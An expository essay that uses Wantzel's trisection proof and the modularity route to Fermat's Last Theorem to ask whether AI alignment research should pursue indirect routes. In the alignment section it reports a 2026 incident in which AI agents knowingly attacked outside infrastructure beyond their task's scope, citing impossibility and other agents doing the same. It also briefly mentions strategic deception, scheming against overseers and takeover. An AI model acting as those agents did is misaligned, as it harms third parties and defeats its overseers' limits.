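# Indirect research routes in mathematics, and whether AI alignment should take them

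## What an indirect research route is

An indirect research route is an attempt to solve a problem by working on something else. Researchers try to prove a statement or develop a theory in another field, and expect a solution to the original problem to follow. Mathematicians have solved several famous problems this way. They have solved others without using the large theory that their colleagues had built for the purpose. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to get AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend, now face a similar choice. Some study current systems and try to fix what goes wrong. Others build theories of reasoning, explanation or learning and hope that these will later yield a solution, although they may have only a few years to find out.

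### Trisecting an angle

Greek geometers looked for a way to divide any given angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked ruler. This can be done for some angles, such as a right angle, because a third of it is 30°, which is half the angle of an equilateral triangle. But in about two thousand years nobody found a method that works for every angle, and in 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that none exists. To prove this, it is enough to show that one angle, such as 60°, cannot be trisected. Math Scholar's *Simple proofs* gives the modern form of the argument in full, and it needs little more than school algebra.

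A ruler-and-compass construction starts with a segment of length 1, which we can place on coordinate axes. New points arise only where two lines, a line and a circle, or two circles cross. Finding where two lines cross takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Finding the other crossings means solving a quadratic equation, which also takes one square root. So every length that ruler and compass can produce can be calculated from the rational numbers (fractions) using those four operations and a finite number of square roots.

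The *degree* of a number is the lowest degree of any nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients that has the number as a root. The square root of 2 has degree 2, because it solves x² − 2 = 0 and no such equation of lower degree. Adding a square root to the system of numbers constructed so far either leaves the system's degree unchanged or doubles it, so that degree is always a power of 2. The degree of each number in the system divides the system's degree, so a constructible length must also have degree 1, 2, 4, 8 or some other power of 2.

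Now suppose that someone could trisect 60°. The result would be an angle of 20°, and dropping a perpendicular from a point at distance 1 along one of its arms would give a segment of length cos 20°. Trigonometry supplies the identity

$$\cos 3\alpha = 4\cos^3\alpha - 3\cos\alpha.$$

With α = 20° the left side is cos 60° = 1/2. Writing x for cos 20° and multiplying by 2 gives

$$8x^3 - 6x - 1 = 0.$$

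If this cubic factored into polynomials of lower degree with rational coefficients, one of them would be linear, so the cubic would have a rational root p/q. In lowest terms, p would have to divide the constant term, 1, and q the leading coefficient, 8. The only candidates are therefore ±1, ±1/2, ±1/4 and ±1/8, and none of these is a root. The cubic therefore does not factor, so cos 20° has degree 3. Since 3 is not a power of 2, no construction exists.

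This example has all the parts of an indirect route. The *target* is the problem that the work is ultimately meant to solve, here whether ruler and compass can trisect every angle. A *direct attack* stays within the terms of the target and uses tools that people have already tried on it. Descartes made one in 1637, which *Why was Wantzel overlooked for a century?* (Lützen, 2009) recounts. He argued that a circle curves in the same way everywhere, so it can fix only one point between two extremes, whereas trisection requires two. This argument is suggestive but proves nothing. The *transfer theorem* is a proved implication from a result in the distant field to the target. Here, the theorem is that if the degree of cos 20° is not a power of 2, then ruler and compass cannot trisect 60°. The *intermediate statement* is what someone must still prove in the distant field before the transfer theorem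 applies, in this case that 8x³ − 6x − 1 does not factor over the rationals.

For trisection, proving the intermediate statement only requires checking eight fractions, and nearly all the work is in proving the transfer theorem. In other cases the intermediate statement can take most of the work, as it did in the last years of work on Fermat's Last Theorem.

Wantzel's own version of the transfer theorem had a gap in its proof. From the chain of quadratic equations he built one polynomial P whose degree is a power of 2, showed that any polynomial sharing one root with P shares them all, and concluded that P does not split. That conclusion does not follow, because (x² − 2)² has the same property and does split. Julius Petersen published the repair in 1877. He showed that P is at worst a power of some polynomial that does not split. The degree of that polynomial divides a power of 2, so it is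 also a power of 2. Lützen found no sign that anyone in the nineteenth century had objected to Wantzel's proof.

For someone who wants to trisect an angle, Wantzel's theorem is a *barrier result*, a proof that a class of methods cannot solve the problem. Such a proof rules out only the methods it covers. Wantzel's theorem does not rule out Archimedes' method, which can trisect any angle using a ruler with two marks.

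### Reductions, untargeted theory and proxy tasks

An indirect route brings in tools that the target's own field lacks. Most restatements of mathematical problems are ordinary reductions within one field. For example, another Greek problem asked for the side of a cube with twice the volume of a given cube of side a. Geometers restated it as a search for two lengths x and y with a/x = x/y = y/2a. The restatement is correct, since it forces x³ = 2a³, but both versions are geometry and the same tools apply to both. Wantzel's proof, by contrast, uses the degree of a number, and Greek geometry had nothing like it. The boundary is not sharp, and it shifts over time. Anyone who learned coordinates at school may well see Wantzel's proof as an ordinary reduction. But in 1837 the algebra was recent, and Lützen traces it to work on a different impossibility, that of solving the general fifth-degree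 equation by a formula with roots.

A second source of confusion is theory that nobody developed with the target problem in mind. Around 1828 Niels Henrik Abel proved that if a number is written with radicals, its degree is a product of some of the exponents of those radicals. When all the radicals are square roots, the degree is a power of 2, which is the hard part of Wantzel's theorem. Abel was working on something else and did not apply the result to geometric constructions, and the fragment containing it was not published until 1839, two years after Wantzel's paper. The mathematics therefore existed for about a decade without anyone applying it to trisection.

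Some people in alignment also defend untargeted theory. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of neural networks, argued that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will help, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. The team agreed that some of the field should work this way, but expected too many researchers to choose it because they enjoy it. Researchers who take an indirect route commit to more than following their curiosity, because they name a target. Outsiders can then ask how the work is supposed to reach that target and whether it is getting closer.

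The same essay describes proxy tasks, which are easy to mistake for intermediate statements. A proxy task stands in for the team's real goal, which it calls a "North Star". The task has a clear criterion of success, and researchers can measure their progress on it with experiments now. The team considers a proxy task good if success would actually make the researchers believe they had come closer to the goal. But success is only evidence of progress, and it can become misleading when researchers optimize for the task. The team's example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. It would score very well on a benchmark of those admissions but miss strategic deception. An intermediate statement doesn't carry this risk, because the transfer theorem guarantees that proving it also proves the target. The usual danger with an indirect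 route is that nobody ever proves the intermediate statement, whereas researchers can succeed completely at a proxy task without getting closer to the target.

### A target without an agreed statement

Alignment is commonly understood as ensuring that AI systems behave in line with human intentions or values (Großmann, 2026, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*). Developers pursue it mainly through training, for instance by having people compare a model's answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. This training is imperfect. In a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which the evaluation group METR investigated, AI agents noted that attacking outside infrastructure went beyond the intended scope of their task, but carried on. One of them said that the task was otherwise impossible and that other agents were doing the same. As systems become more capable, the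 feared consequences of imperfect alignment extend to loss of human control.

A transfer theorem needs a conclusion as exact as its premises, and alignment researchers have not agreed on one. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, ask what researchers want to align, and to what, and find three incompatible sets of answers in the literature. For some researchers, alignment means that a model's measurable behaviour matches its developers' intentions. Others judge deployed systems by their effects on society. A third group is concerned with what very capable future systems will optimise for, and wants to prevent them from taking over. These aims can conflict in practice. Reducing a model's tendency to make things up limits the spread of misinformation, but researchers worried about takeover may object because it also makes the model more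 competent and perhaps better at scheming against its overseers.

Formal definitions exist. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) defines an optimizer as a map that takes an amount of optimizing power, a function that assigns values to states of the world, and a starting probability distribution over those states, and returns a new distribution. The expected value never falls as the power increases. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem as the distance between what people really want from a model and the substitute measure that its training rewards. Both definitions can support theorems, but they describe different objects, so a theorem about one need not imply anything about the other. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats alignment as a class of problems. Großmann adds that the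 target of alignment changes, because values change over time and the use of AI may itself change them.

*Alignment via Generalization* points out that when the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker decides success, meeting the criterion is the same as achieving the goal. In alignment, by contrast, a proof can at best establish something about a formal stand-in for what people actually want. Connecting the stand-in to what people want still takes argument and evidence, so even a completed route would share some of the weakness of a proxy task.

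The contrast is real, but one can exaggerate it. Mathematicians have also disagreed about what would count as a solution. Most of Wantzel's contemporaries thought that solving a construction problem meant producing a construction. According to Lützen, this is the main reason they ignored Wantzel's proof that certain constructions were impossible. Abel had urged mathematicians to ask whether a solution exists before looking for it. Still, everyone in that dispute knew exactly which operations a ruler and compass allowed. Großmann doubts that alignment as a whole is solvable but accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. An *agenda*, meaning a sustained programme of alignment research with a stated account of how it would help, can therefore focus on a part of the problem that has an exact statement, but it should then explain how much of the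 whole problem that part covers.

### Two questions for every case

Two questions apply to any indirect route, finished or not: what linked the distant work to the target, and what could an observer have known at the time? The link might be a theorem, a conjecture, an analogy between two fields, or only a belief that deeper understanding is bound to help. The second question has to be answered from dated evidence, because a successful route looks inevitable in hindsight. This evidence shows which parts had been proved by then and whether the work had produced a *partial return*, which is a result about the target or a weaker form of it, obtained before the route was complete.

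For trisection, the answers changed a good deal between 1637 and 1837. By 1637, Descartes had claimed that constructible problems reduce to quadratic equations and had seen that trisection leads to a cubic. An observer at the time had most of the link to algebra but little reason to expect the rest, because nobody could show that no chain of quadratics yields the root of such a cubic. Descartes admitted that his equations did not explain the impossibility and relied instead on an argument about curvature.

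By 1801 the outlook was much better, because algebra had brought partial progress on ruler-and-compass problems as a class. Carl Friedrich Gauss had used it to construct regular polygons that the Greeks never managed, including one with 17 sides, and had published the results. He also stated, without proof, that no regular polygons beyond those on his list were constructible. The nine-sided polygon is not on the list. Its central angle is 40°, a third of 120°, which is easy to construct. Anyone who believed Gauss could therefore have deduced, 36 years before Wantzel, that trisection was impossible in general.

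Few people seem to have drawn the conclusion. The finished proof appeared in one of the two leading mathematical journals of the day but was then overlooked for about a century. Felix Klein, who lectured on these problems in 1895, apparently did not know of it. The work itself is therefore better evidence of what an observer could have known than its reputation among contemporaries.

Famous successes are also a biased sample. Lützen remarks that most published results in mathematics are more or less overlooked and never enter the histories. A route that ended without a result is even less likely to be mentioned, and nobody keeps a count of the theories that failed to solve the problem they were built for. The well-known cases can show how a route worked, but not how likely a new one is to work. Even a sign that appeared early in every success, as Gauss's polygons did for trisection, is weak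 evidence until we know how often it also appeared in routes that failed.

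## Fermat's Last Theorem, modularity and the Langlands program

Fermat's Last Theorem states that the equation xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in nonzero whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it in the margin of a book in the late 1630s, and Andrew Wiles completed a proof in September 1994 with the help of Richard Taylor. By then mathematicians working on the equation itself had proved the theorem for every exponent up to about four million. Wiles's proof covers all exponents, but most of it concerns elliptic curves and modular forms, which have no obvious connection with Fermat's equation.

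### The direct attack

A solution for the exponent 15 would also give one for the exponent 5, because x¹⁵ = (x³)⁵. It is therefore enough to prove the theorem for n = 4 and for every odd prime n. Fermat left a proof for 4. Over the next two centuries others proved it for 3, 5 and 7, but each exponent needed its own argument.

Ernst Kummer found the first argument that covers many exponents at once, in work that Cox (1993), in *Introduction to Fermat's Last Theorem*, dates to 1844–1847. For an odd prime p, Kummer moved yᵖ to the other side of the equation and split the difference into p factors, one for each k from 0 to p − 1:

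$$x^p = \prod_{k=0}^{p-1}\left(z-\zeta^k y\right).$$

Here ζ is a complex number other than 1 whose pth power is 1. In the simpler case, where p divides none of x, y and z, no two factors on the right have a common factor. The product of all the factors is a pth power. If numbers built from ζ split into primes in only one way, as whole numbers do, each factor must be a pth power times a divisor of 1. That leads to a contradiction.

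Unique factorization fails at p = 23 and at every larger prime. Kummer repaired the argument by adding "ideal numbers", which restore unique factorization. Ideal numbers fall into finitely many classes, and the number of classes, h, called the class number, measures how badly ordinary factorization fails. In the enlarged system, each factor is the pth power of an ideal number. If p is *regular*, meaning that it does not divide h, this ideal number must correspond to an ordinary one, and the original argument works.

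Kummer also found a test for regularity. The Bernoulli numbers are the fractions Bₙ in the expansion

$$\frac{x}{e^x-1} = \sum_{n\ge 0} \frac{B_n}{n!}x^n,$$

and p is regular exactly when it divides none of the numerators of B₂, B₄, …, Bₚ₋₃. Below 100 only 37, 59 and 67 fail. Kummer published further criteria for some irregular primes in 1857, and after Harry Vandiver filled gaps in them in the 1920s, the theorem held for all exponents below 100.

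Mathematicians then did the checking by computer. Samuel Wagstaff reached 125,000 in 1976, which meant that any counterexample had to involve numbers with more than 1.9 million digits. By 1992 the limit was four million. Checks of the simpler case went further, because Arthur Wieferich had shown in 1909 that it has a solution only if 2ᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by p². This condition is quick to test and almost never holds. By 1971 the test had ruled out solutions in the simpler case for all primes below three billion.

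This was strong evidence that the theorem was true, but no amount of checking could prove it for infinitely many primes. In 1983, Gerd Faltings came closer to a general result by proving a conjecture about a wide class of equations. It implies that for each exponent from 4 up, Fermat's equation has at most finitely many solutions without a common factor. Others used this result to show that the proportion of exponents up to N for which Fermat's Last Theorem could fail shrinks to zero as N grows, though it could still fail for infinitely many exponents.

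According to Cox, Kummer built ideal numbers mainly to find reciprocity laws, which describe how the solvability of an equation modulo one prime depends on another prime. He found that ideal numbers also helped with Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Elliptic curves and modular forms

An elliptic curve over the rational numbers has an equation of the form y² = cubic in x, with rational coefficients and three distinct roots, together with one extra point at infinity. For a prime ℓ, we can also look for solutions modulo ℓ, where there are only finitely many values to try. The number of points is always close to ℓ + 1, so it is natural to record the discrepancy

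$$d_\ell = \ell + 1 - (\text{number of points modulo } \ell).$$

In *Galois Representations and Modular Forms*, Ribet (1995) works through the curve y² + y = x³ − x², which a change of variables brings into the form above. Modulo 2, all four choices of x and y satisfy the equation. The point at infinity brings the total to five, so d₂ = 3 − 5 = −2. Similar counts give d₃ = −1 and d₅ = 1, with no apparent pattern.

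Modular forms come from complex analysis. They are functions f(z), defined for complex numbers z with positive imaginary part, that satisfy a very strong symmetry condition. For the forms of weight 2 and level N, the condition is

$$f\left(\frac{az+b}{cz+d}\right) = (cz+d)^2 f(z)$$

for all whole numbers a, b, c, d with ad − bc = 1 and c divisible by N. The forms in this story are *cusp forms*, which also vanish at certain limiting points called cusps. Since the condition includes f(z + 1) = f(z), such a form has an expansion in powers of q = e^{2πiz}. Up to a constant factor, there is exactly one cusp form of weight 2 and level 11:

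$$q\prod_{m\ge1}(1-q^m)^2(1-q^{11m})^2 = q - 2q^2 - q^3 + 2q^4 + q^5 + \cdots$$

The coefficients of q², q³ and q⁵ are −2, −1 and 1, the same numbers that came from counting points. The agreement continues for every prime except 11, where the curve degenerates. An elliptic curve is *modular* if some cusp form of weight 2 matches its discrepancies in this way.

Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura proposed in the 1950s and 1960s that every elliptic curve over the rationals is modular. The level of the corresponding modular form should equal the curve's *conductor*, a whole number divisible by exactly the primes at which the curve degenerates. Wiles (1995) notes in *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem* that the conjecture only became widely known in 1967, through a paper in which André Weil set it as an exercise for the reader and gave conceptual evidence for it. Numerical checks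 confirmed many cases, and in 1971 Shimura proved it for curves with an unusual extra symmetry called complex multiplication.

### From a solution to an impossible form

Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p of at least 5, where a, b and c have no common factor. After rearranging the solution, we can assume that b is even and that a leaves remainder 3 on division by 4. Now consider the elliptic curve

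$$y^2 = x(x-a^p)(x+b^p).$$

Yves Hellegouarch had already written down a curve of this type in 1975. According to Cox, most earlier work connecting Fermat's equation with elliptic curves used known facts about the equation to prove things about the curves. Gerhard Frey reversed the direction in the mid-1980s (1985 according to Wiles, 1984 according to the citation for his 2016 Abel Prize). He argued that this curve would be too strange to be modular. If so, the conjecture of Taniyama and Shimura would imply Fermat's Last Theorem.

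The strangeness lies in two numbers attached to the curve. Its conductor is the product of the primes dividing abc, each taken once. A curve whose conductor has no repeated prime factor is *semistable*. The other number, the minimal discriminant, is

$$\Delta = \frac{(abc)^{2p}}{2^8}.$$

Every odd prime thus appears in Δ to a power divisible by p. Only 2 is an exception, because p does not divide 8.

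The curve's Galois representations show why this matters. The points of an elliptic curve can be added to one another, and the points for which the sum of p copies is zero form a p × p grid. Their coordinates are roots of polynomials with rational coefficients. Symmetries among these roots permute the grid's points and preserve addition, so each symmetry acts on the grid as a 2 × 2 matrix with entries modulo p. A *Galois representation* uses matrices in this way to describe the symmetries among the roots of polynomial equations. Modular forms also have Galois representations, which Martin Eichler and Shimura constructed for weight 2.

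A prime at which a semistable curve degenerates usually affects this representation, and mathematicians then call the representation ramified at that prime. The effect disappears if p divides the exponent of that prime in Δ. For Frey's curve this happens at every odd prime other than p, and at p the behaviour is as mild as possible. So although the curve may degenerate at many primes, its representation modulo p looks as if it came from something that degenerates only at 2.

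Frey tried to turn this into a proof that the curve is not modular, but his argument had serious gaps. In a letter to Jean-François Mestre in August 1985, Jean-Pierre Serre identified what was missing. He considered a modular form of level N that gives rise to an irreducible representation modulo p (one that does not break up into smaller pieces), where a prime divides N exactly once and the representation shows no trace of that prime. He conjectured that some form of the lower level, N divided by that prime, gives the same representation. People expected this to be easy to prove and nicknamed it "epsilon", the mathematician's symbol for something small. It turned out to be hard, but Kenneth Ribet proved what was needed in the summer of 1986 and published the proof in 1990.

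If Frey's curve is modular, its representation modulo p comes from a cusp form of weight 2 whose level is the product of all the primes dividing abc. A theorem of Barry Mazur implies that this representation is irreducible. Ribet's theorem then lets us remove the odd primes from the level one at a time, leaving only 2. So there must be a nonzero cusp form of weight 2 and level 2.

No such form exists. If f has weight 2 and level 2, the expression f(z)dz stays the same under all the transformations in the definition. It therefore defines a differential without poles on the surface X₀(2), which we get by gluing together the points that these transformations identify and filling in the cusps. This surface covers X₀(1), which is a sphere, three times over. The Riemann–Hurwitz formula calculates its genus g, the number of holes, from the places where the three sheets meet:

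$$2g-2 = 3\cdot(-2) + (1+1+2) = -2.$$

The terms 1, 1 and 2 come from the cusp of X₀(1) and from its two points with extra symmetry. So g = 0, and X₀(2) is also a sphere. A differential on a sphere with coordinate t has the form h(t)dt, and if it has no poles, then h has none at finite t. Near infinity, the substitution s = 1/t gives dt = −ds/s², so the differential stays finite there only if h(t) shrinks at least as fast as 1/t². Then h has no poles and tends to zero at infinity, so it is zero everywhere by Liouville's theorem. Hence f = 0, and the supposed solution to Fermat's equation cannot exist.

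From 1986 on, mathematicians had a complete transfer theorem showing that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the intermediate statement that all semistable elliptic curves over the rationals are modular.

### What experts expected

The Abel Prize citation says that the modularity conjecture was then "widely believed to be completely inaccessible". The prize committee wrote this in 2016 and had every reason to stress how surprising the proof had been, but the state of the subject in the 1980s supports the claim. Mathematicians had good reasons to believe the conjecture but almost no way to prove it. Before Wiles's work, they knew modularity for only finitely many curves, up to isomorphism over the complex numbers. Shimura's curves with complex multiplication were no help, because a semistable curve over the rationals never has complex multiplication. Mathematicians had a well-developed method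 for getting from modular forms to Galois representations, but Wiles recalled that there had been no progress in the other direction outside the special case of weight 1.

It was not clear that modularity was the best route to Fermat's Last Theorem. Cox lists two others that were open by the late 1980s, one through an inequality for surfaces defined over the integers and the other through a conjecture by Paul Vojta about the size of rational solutions. Each would have proved the theorem only for large exponents. In 1988 Yoichi Miyaoka announced a proof of the inequality, which caused great excitement in the press, but he withdrew it a week later because of an error.

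In 1995, after Wiles had succeeded, Ribet gave a similar assessment of a stronger conjecture of Serre's. Under this conjecture, every irreducible Galois representation by 2 × 2 matrices over a finite field that satisfies a simple parity condition comes from a modular form. Ribet wrote that the conjecture "currently seems intractable" and that there was no evident strategy for proving it. Chandrashekhar Khare and Jean-Pierre Wintenberger completed a proof in 2008, and its core was the method that Wiles had introduced shortly before Ribet wrote. Experts were sincerely pessimistic in both cases, but mostly because they knew of no method that would work, and a new method could quickly change their assessment.

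### How Wiles and Taylor proved modularity

Wiles began to work on the problem in the late summer of 1986, as soon as he heard of Ribet's result. His field was Iwasawa theory, which studies class numbers like Kummer's in infinite towers of number systems. He studied a curve's Galois representations modulo the powers of a single prime. If the representations modulo 3, 9, 27 and so on all come from one modular form, the curve is modular. The more obvious approach would have been to show that the representations modulo 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on are all modular.

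The proof therefore has a starting point and a lifting step. Wiles first hoped to start at the prime 2. After several months he realized that 3 was better, because of a theorem that Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell had proved around 1980. Their theorem applies to representations whose matrices form a solvable group, which is a group built up in steps from commutative ones. The invertible 2 × 2 matrices modulo 3 form such a group, but those modulo 5 do not. The theorem shows that the representation modulo 3 of any elliptic curve over the rationals is modular if it is irreducible.

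The lifting step has to show that if the representation modulo 3 is modular, so is the full 3-adic one, which combines the representations modulo all powers of 3. Karl Rubin and Alice Silverberg called this the modular lifting conjecture in their report on the 1993 lectures (*Wiles' proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*). Wiles considered together all the lifts of the given representation that could plausibly come from modular forms, meaning those that satisfy suitable conditions at each prime, instead of working one curve at a time. Mazur had shown in the 1980s that a single ring R, the *deformation ring*, describes all such lifts. A lift with entries in a ring B corresponds to a map from R to B. A second ring T, the *Hecke ring*, likewise describes the lifts that do come from modular forms. It has a concrete definition as a ring of operators on a space of modular forms.

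Every lift from a modular form is a plausible lift, which gives a map from R onto T. If this map is an isomorphism, every plausible lift comes from a modular form. Mathematicians call such results "R = T" theorems.

For several years this translation made the problem more natural but no easier. Wiles describes the spring of 1991 as the turning point, when he found that he could compare the two rings using two numbers. One measures the size of R near a given lift, and the other measures how many congruences link the corresponding modular form to other forms. The first is never smaller than the second, and if they are equal then R = T. This let him start with the strictest conditions on the lifts and relax them one prime at a time. It also reduced the remaining work to bounding the Selmer group, which resembles the class groups of Iwasawa theory. In August 1991 he learned of a new construction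 by Matthias Flach and abandoned his own approach to work on extending Flach's. By the autumn of 1992 he believed that he had the bound.

That left curves whose representation modulo 3 is reducible, where the Langlands–Tunnell theorem gives no starting point. In May 1993 a construction in a paper by Mazur suggested a way around this. Let E be such a curve. There are infinitely many elliptic curves with the same representation modulo 5 as E, and Wiles showed that one can choose a suitable curve E′ among them whose representation modulo 3 is irreducible. The argument then goes through these steps:

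1. The Langlands–Tunnell theorem and the lifting step, applied at 3, show that E′ is modular.
2. The representation of E′ modulo 5 is therefore modular.
3. E has the same representation modulo 5, so that one is modular as well.
4. The lifting step, applied at 5, shows that E is modular.

This switch requires the representation of E modulo 5 to be irreducible. For a semistable curve, the representations modulo 3 and modulo 5 are never both reducible.

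Wiles presented the proof in Cambridge on 21–23 June 1993. While answering questions from Nicholas Katz, who was checking the manuscript, he discovered a problem in the extension of Flach's construction, and by the autumn it was clear that this part was incomplete. The rest of the proof held, and it established for the first time that infinitely many essentially different curves are modular. Ribet presented this as the main achievement when he lectured on the subject in August 1994, while the gap was still open.

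Taylor joined Wiles in January 1994 to repair the construction. The repair failed, and they spent months on an alternative using the prime 2, which failed too. In September Wiles took one last look at the original argument, mainly to state precisely what was wrong with it. On the 19th he saw that the approach he had given up in 1991 could be made to work.

To repair the proof, Wiles and Taylor allowed the lifts to be ramified at a set of carefully chosen auxiliary primes, which enlarges both R and T in a controlled way. They repeated this with larger and larger primes and combined the results into a limit, a step now known as patching. Calegari (2021), in *Reciprocity in the Langlands program since Fermat's Last Theorem*, explains why the limit is easier to handle than the original rings. On the R side, a power series ring maps onto the limit of the Hecke rings, which is at least as large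 as a power series ring in the same number of variables. The two sides therefore have the same dimension, so the map is injective and hence an isomorphism. Undoing the enlargement then gives R = T for the original rings. The two papers appeared in 1995.

Christophe Breuil, Brian Conrad, Fred Diamond and Taylor extended the result to all elliptic curves over the rationals in 2001. They needed a way to handle curves that behave badly at 3, and Breuil had just found one while working on a different question. Calegari calls the timing a happy coincidence, although Breuil knew that his theory might be useful for this problem.

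### The Langlands program

In January 1967 Langlands set out a much wider set of conjectures in a letter to Weil. An *automorphic form* is a function with very strong symmetry, and modular forms are the simplest important kind. Langlands proposed that automorphic forms correspond quite generally to Galois representations. Forms attached to n × n matrices should match n-dimensional representations that come from systems of polynomial equations. A form and a representation match when their L-functions are equal. An L-function is a function of a complex variable that combines one piece of data for every prime, such as the discrepancies dₗ. For n = 1 the correspondence is class field theory, an older subject that grew out of the reciprocity laws Kummer was after. For n = 2 it includes the modularity of elliptic curves.

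The second main idea is *functoriality*. If a rule turns 2 × 2 matrices into 4 × 4 matrices and respects multiplication, we can easily get a new Galois representation by applying the rule to every matrix in an existing one. But if Galois representations correspond to automorphic forms, there must be a parallel operation that turns an automorphic form for 2 × 2 matrices into one for 4 × 4 matrices, and proving that it exists can be very hard. Langlands's part of the Langlands–Tunnell theorem relies on an early case called base change, which on the Galois side amounts to ignoring some of the symmetries.

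Mathematicians want the correspondence partly because it would help prove a conjecture of Helmut Hasse and Weil about the zeta function of a system of polynomial equations. This function combines the numbers of solutions modulo each prime. The series that defines it converges only in part of the complex plane, and the conjecture says that the function extends to the whole plane and has a certain symmetry. Automorphic L-functions are already known to have both properties, so expressing the zeta function in terms of them proves the conjecture. Gee (2025), in *Modularity theorems for abelian surfaces*, writes that all progress on the conjecture since the early cases has come through the Langlands program. The program is clearly an indirect route to this conjecture, with a transfer theorem that is fairly straightforward once the correspondence is available.

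Wiles's method has driven much of the progress since 1995. A crucial addition was Taylor's idea of *potential modularity*, which means that a curve becomes modular once we enlarge the number system over which we consider it. This is weaker than modularity but often much easier to prove, and it was enough for the Sato–Tate conjecture. That conjecture concerns the discrepancies of an elliptic curve without complex multiplication. They always lie between −2√ℓ and 2√ℓ, and if we divide them by 2√ℓ, the resulting numbers t should be spread between −1 and 1 with density

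$$\frac{2}{\pi}\sqrt{1-t^2}.$$

Taylor, Laurent Clozel, Michael Harris and Nicholas Shepherd-Barron announced a proof for a large class of curves in 2006, and Taylor and other colleagues removed the restriction by 2011. The theorem is about counting solutions, and its statement does not involve automorphic forms, so the program produced a result outside its own subject.

In 2024 Dennis Gaitsgory, Sam Raskin and seven colleagues proved the geometric Langlands conjecture in a series of five papers, ending with Gaitsgory and Raskin's *Proof of the geometric Langlands conjecture V* (2024). The geometric version replaces the rational numbers with a surface, Galois representations with geometric objects that describe what happens as one travels around loops on the surface, and automorphic forms with structures called sheaves. The proof does not establish the correspondence for number systems such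 as the rationals. In *Geometric Langlands in positive characteristic from characteristic zero* (2025), Gaitsgory and Raskin extended the geometric theory to positive characteristic, a setting closer to arithmetic.

The 2025 work on abelian surfaces continues Wiles's more directly. Abelian surfaces are the two-dimensional analogue of elliptic curves, and many of them come from equations y² = f(x) where f has degree 5 or 6. In 2021 George Boxer, Frank Calegari, Toby Gee and Vincent Pilloni proved that all abelian surfaces over the rationals are potentially modular, which settled the Hasse–Weil conjecture for them. They could prove full modularity for infinitely many surfaces of the typical kind, but these made up 0% of the total. *Modularity theorems for abelian surfaces* (2025), by Boxer, Calegari and colleagues, raised this to a positive proportion. Gee estimates that the theorem covers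 about 12% of equations sampled in a natural way. In a standard database, it applies to 11,384 of 63,107 curves of the typical kind.

Their argument follows the pattern of the switch between 3 and 5, but uses the primes 2 and 3. Given an abelian surface A that satisfies certain conditions at these primes, they find a second surface B that has the same representation modulo 3 and whose representation modulo 2 they can show is modular. A lifting theorem then shows that B is modular, so the shared representation modulo 3 is modular, and a second application of the theorem shows that A is modular. To show that the representation of B modulo 2 is modular, they use a case of functoriality that passes from 2 × 2 to 4 × 4 matrices, along with modularity results for two-dimensional representations that others had proved since 1995 by extending Wiles's method. The hardest new step deals with a mismatch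 in weight between the modular form that the known starting point gives and the one that an abelian surface needs. The lifting step at first yields only a generalized form, which they then have to show is an ordinary one.

Gu (2025), in *Potential Automorphy of K3 Surfaces with Large Picard Rank*, used the 2021 techniques to prove potential modularity for a family of K3 surfaces, another kind of two-dimensional geometric object. In March 2026 Wiersema, in *Partial Weight One Modularity for Galois Representations*, proved a conjecture of Diamond and Shu Sasaki for certain small weights. The conjecture describes which representations modulo p come from modular forms of an unusual type, using only the representations' behaviour at p. *Iwahori Fundamental Local Equivalence* (2026) continued work on the geometric side. The most notable use of automorphic forms in 2026 was in the proof of the Riemann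 hypothesis in November.

Most of the program is still unproved. The correspondence for general n and functoriality both remain conjectures. Even for abelian surfaces over the rationals, the 2025 theorem leaves out the large majority of typical cases. For elliptic curves over number systems larger than the rationals, modularity has been proved completely in some cases, such as real quadratic fields, and partially in others. Mathematicians also lack a general way to get from potential modularity to modularity. Wiles told Calegari that he had started to look for one in the 1990s and had completely misjudged how hard it would be.

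The program is also hard to understand as a whole. For Quanta Magazine's *What Is Math's Mysterious Langlands Program Really About?* (2026), Natalie Wolchover asked several experts whether the average participant at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians would have a decent understanding of it or no idea. David Ben-Zvi, who works on its geometric side, thought "no idea" was more likely. Outsiders have to judge the program's progress mainly by results like Sato–Tate, which can be stated without the theory.

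### Did the Langlands program solve Fermat?

The claim that the Langlands program contributed to the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has some merit. Wiles proved a case of the Langlands correspondence, and Fermat's Last Theorem followed. He calls the Langlands–Tunnell theorem crucial. Without it he would have had no modular representation to lift, and his switch to the prime 5 also depends on it.

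The modularity conjecture is older than the Langlands program. Taniyama and Shimura arrived at it by studying elliptic curves and modular forms, and Langlands's general conjectures later included it as a special case. Of the program's results up to 1994, Wiles's proof uses mainly base change and the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which was built on it. The other main ingredients were Mazur's deformation theory, Ribet's work on congruences between modular forms, ideas from Iwasawa theory, and a criterion from commutative algebra that Wiles found himself. The program arguably gained more from the proof than it contributed. Calegari describes the method of Taylor and Wiles as the most successful technique so far for proving cases of the Langlands correspondence.

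No one developed modularity or the Langlands program in order to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, either. For about thirty years, mathematicians worked on modularity without that goal. Cox remarked in 1993 that a proof of the modularity conjecture would have excited number theorists even if it had no connection with Fermat. Frey, Serre and Ribet turned it into a route to Fermat within about two years, after most of the theory was already in place. Wiles did bet deliberately on an indirect route, and it took him eight years. His bet was less risky than it looks, because proving modularity for only some curves would still have been an important result, as Ribet's 1994 lecture shows.

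However, the route through modularity gave no partial results on Fermat's equation. The direct approach steadily proved the theorem for more exponents, up to four million by 1992. Proving that some elliptic curves were modular ruled out no new exponent, because nobody knew which semistable curve a counterexample would produce. Until the proof was complete, anyone who compared the two approaches by their results on Fermat's equation would have preferred the direct one.

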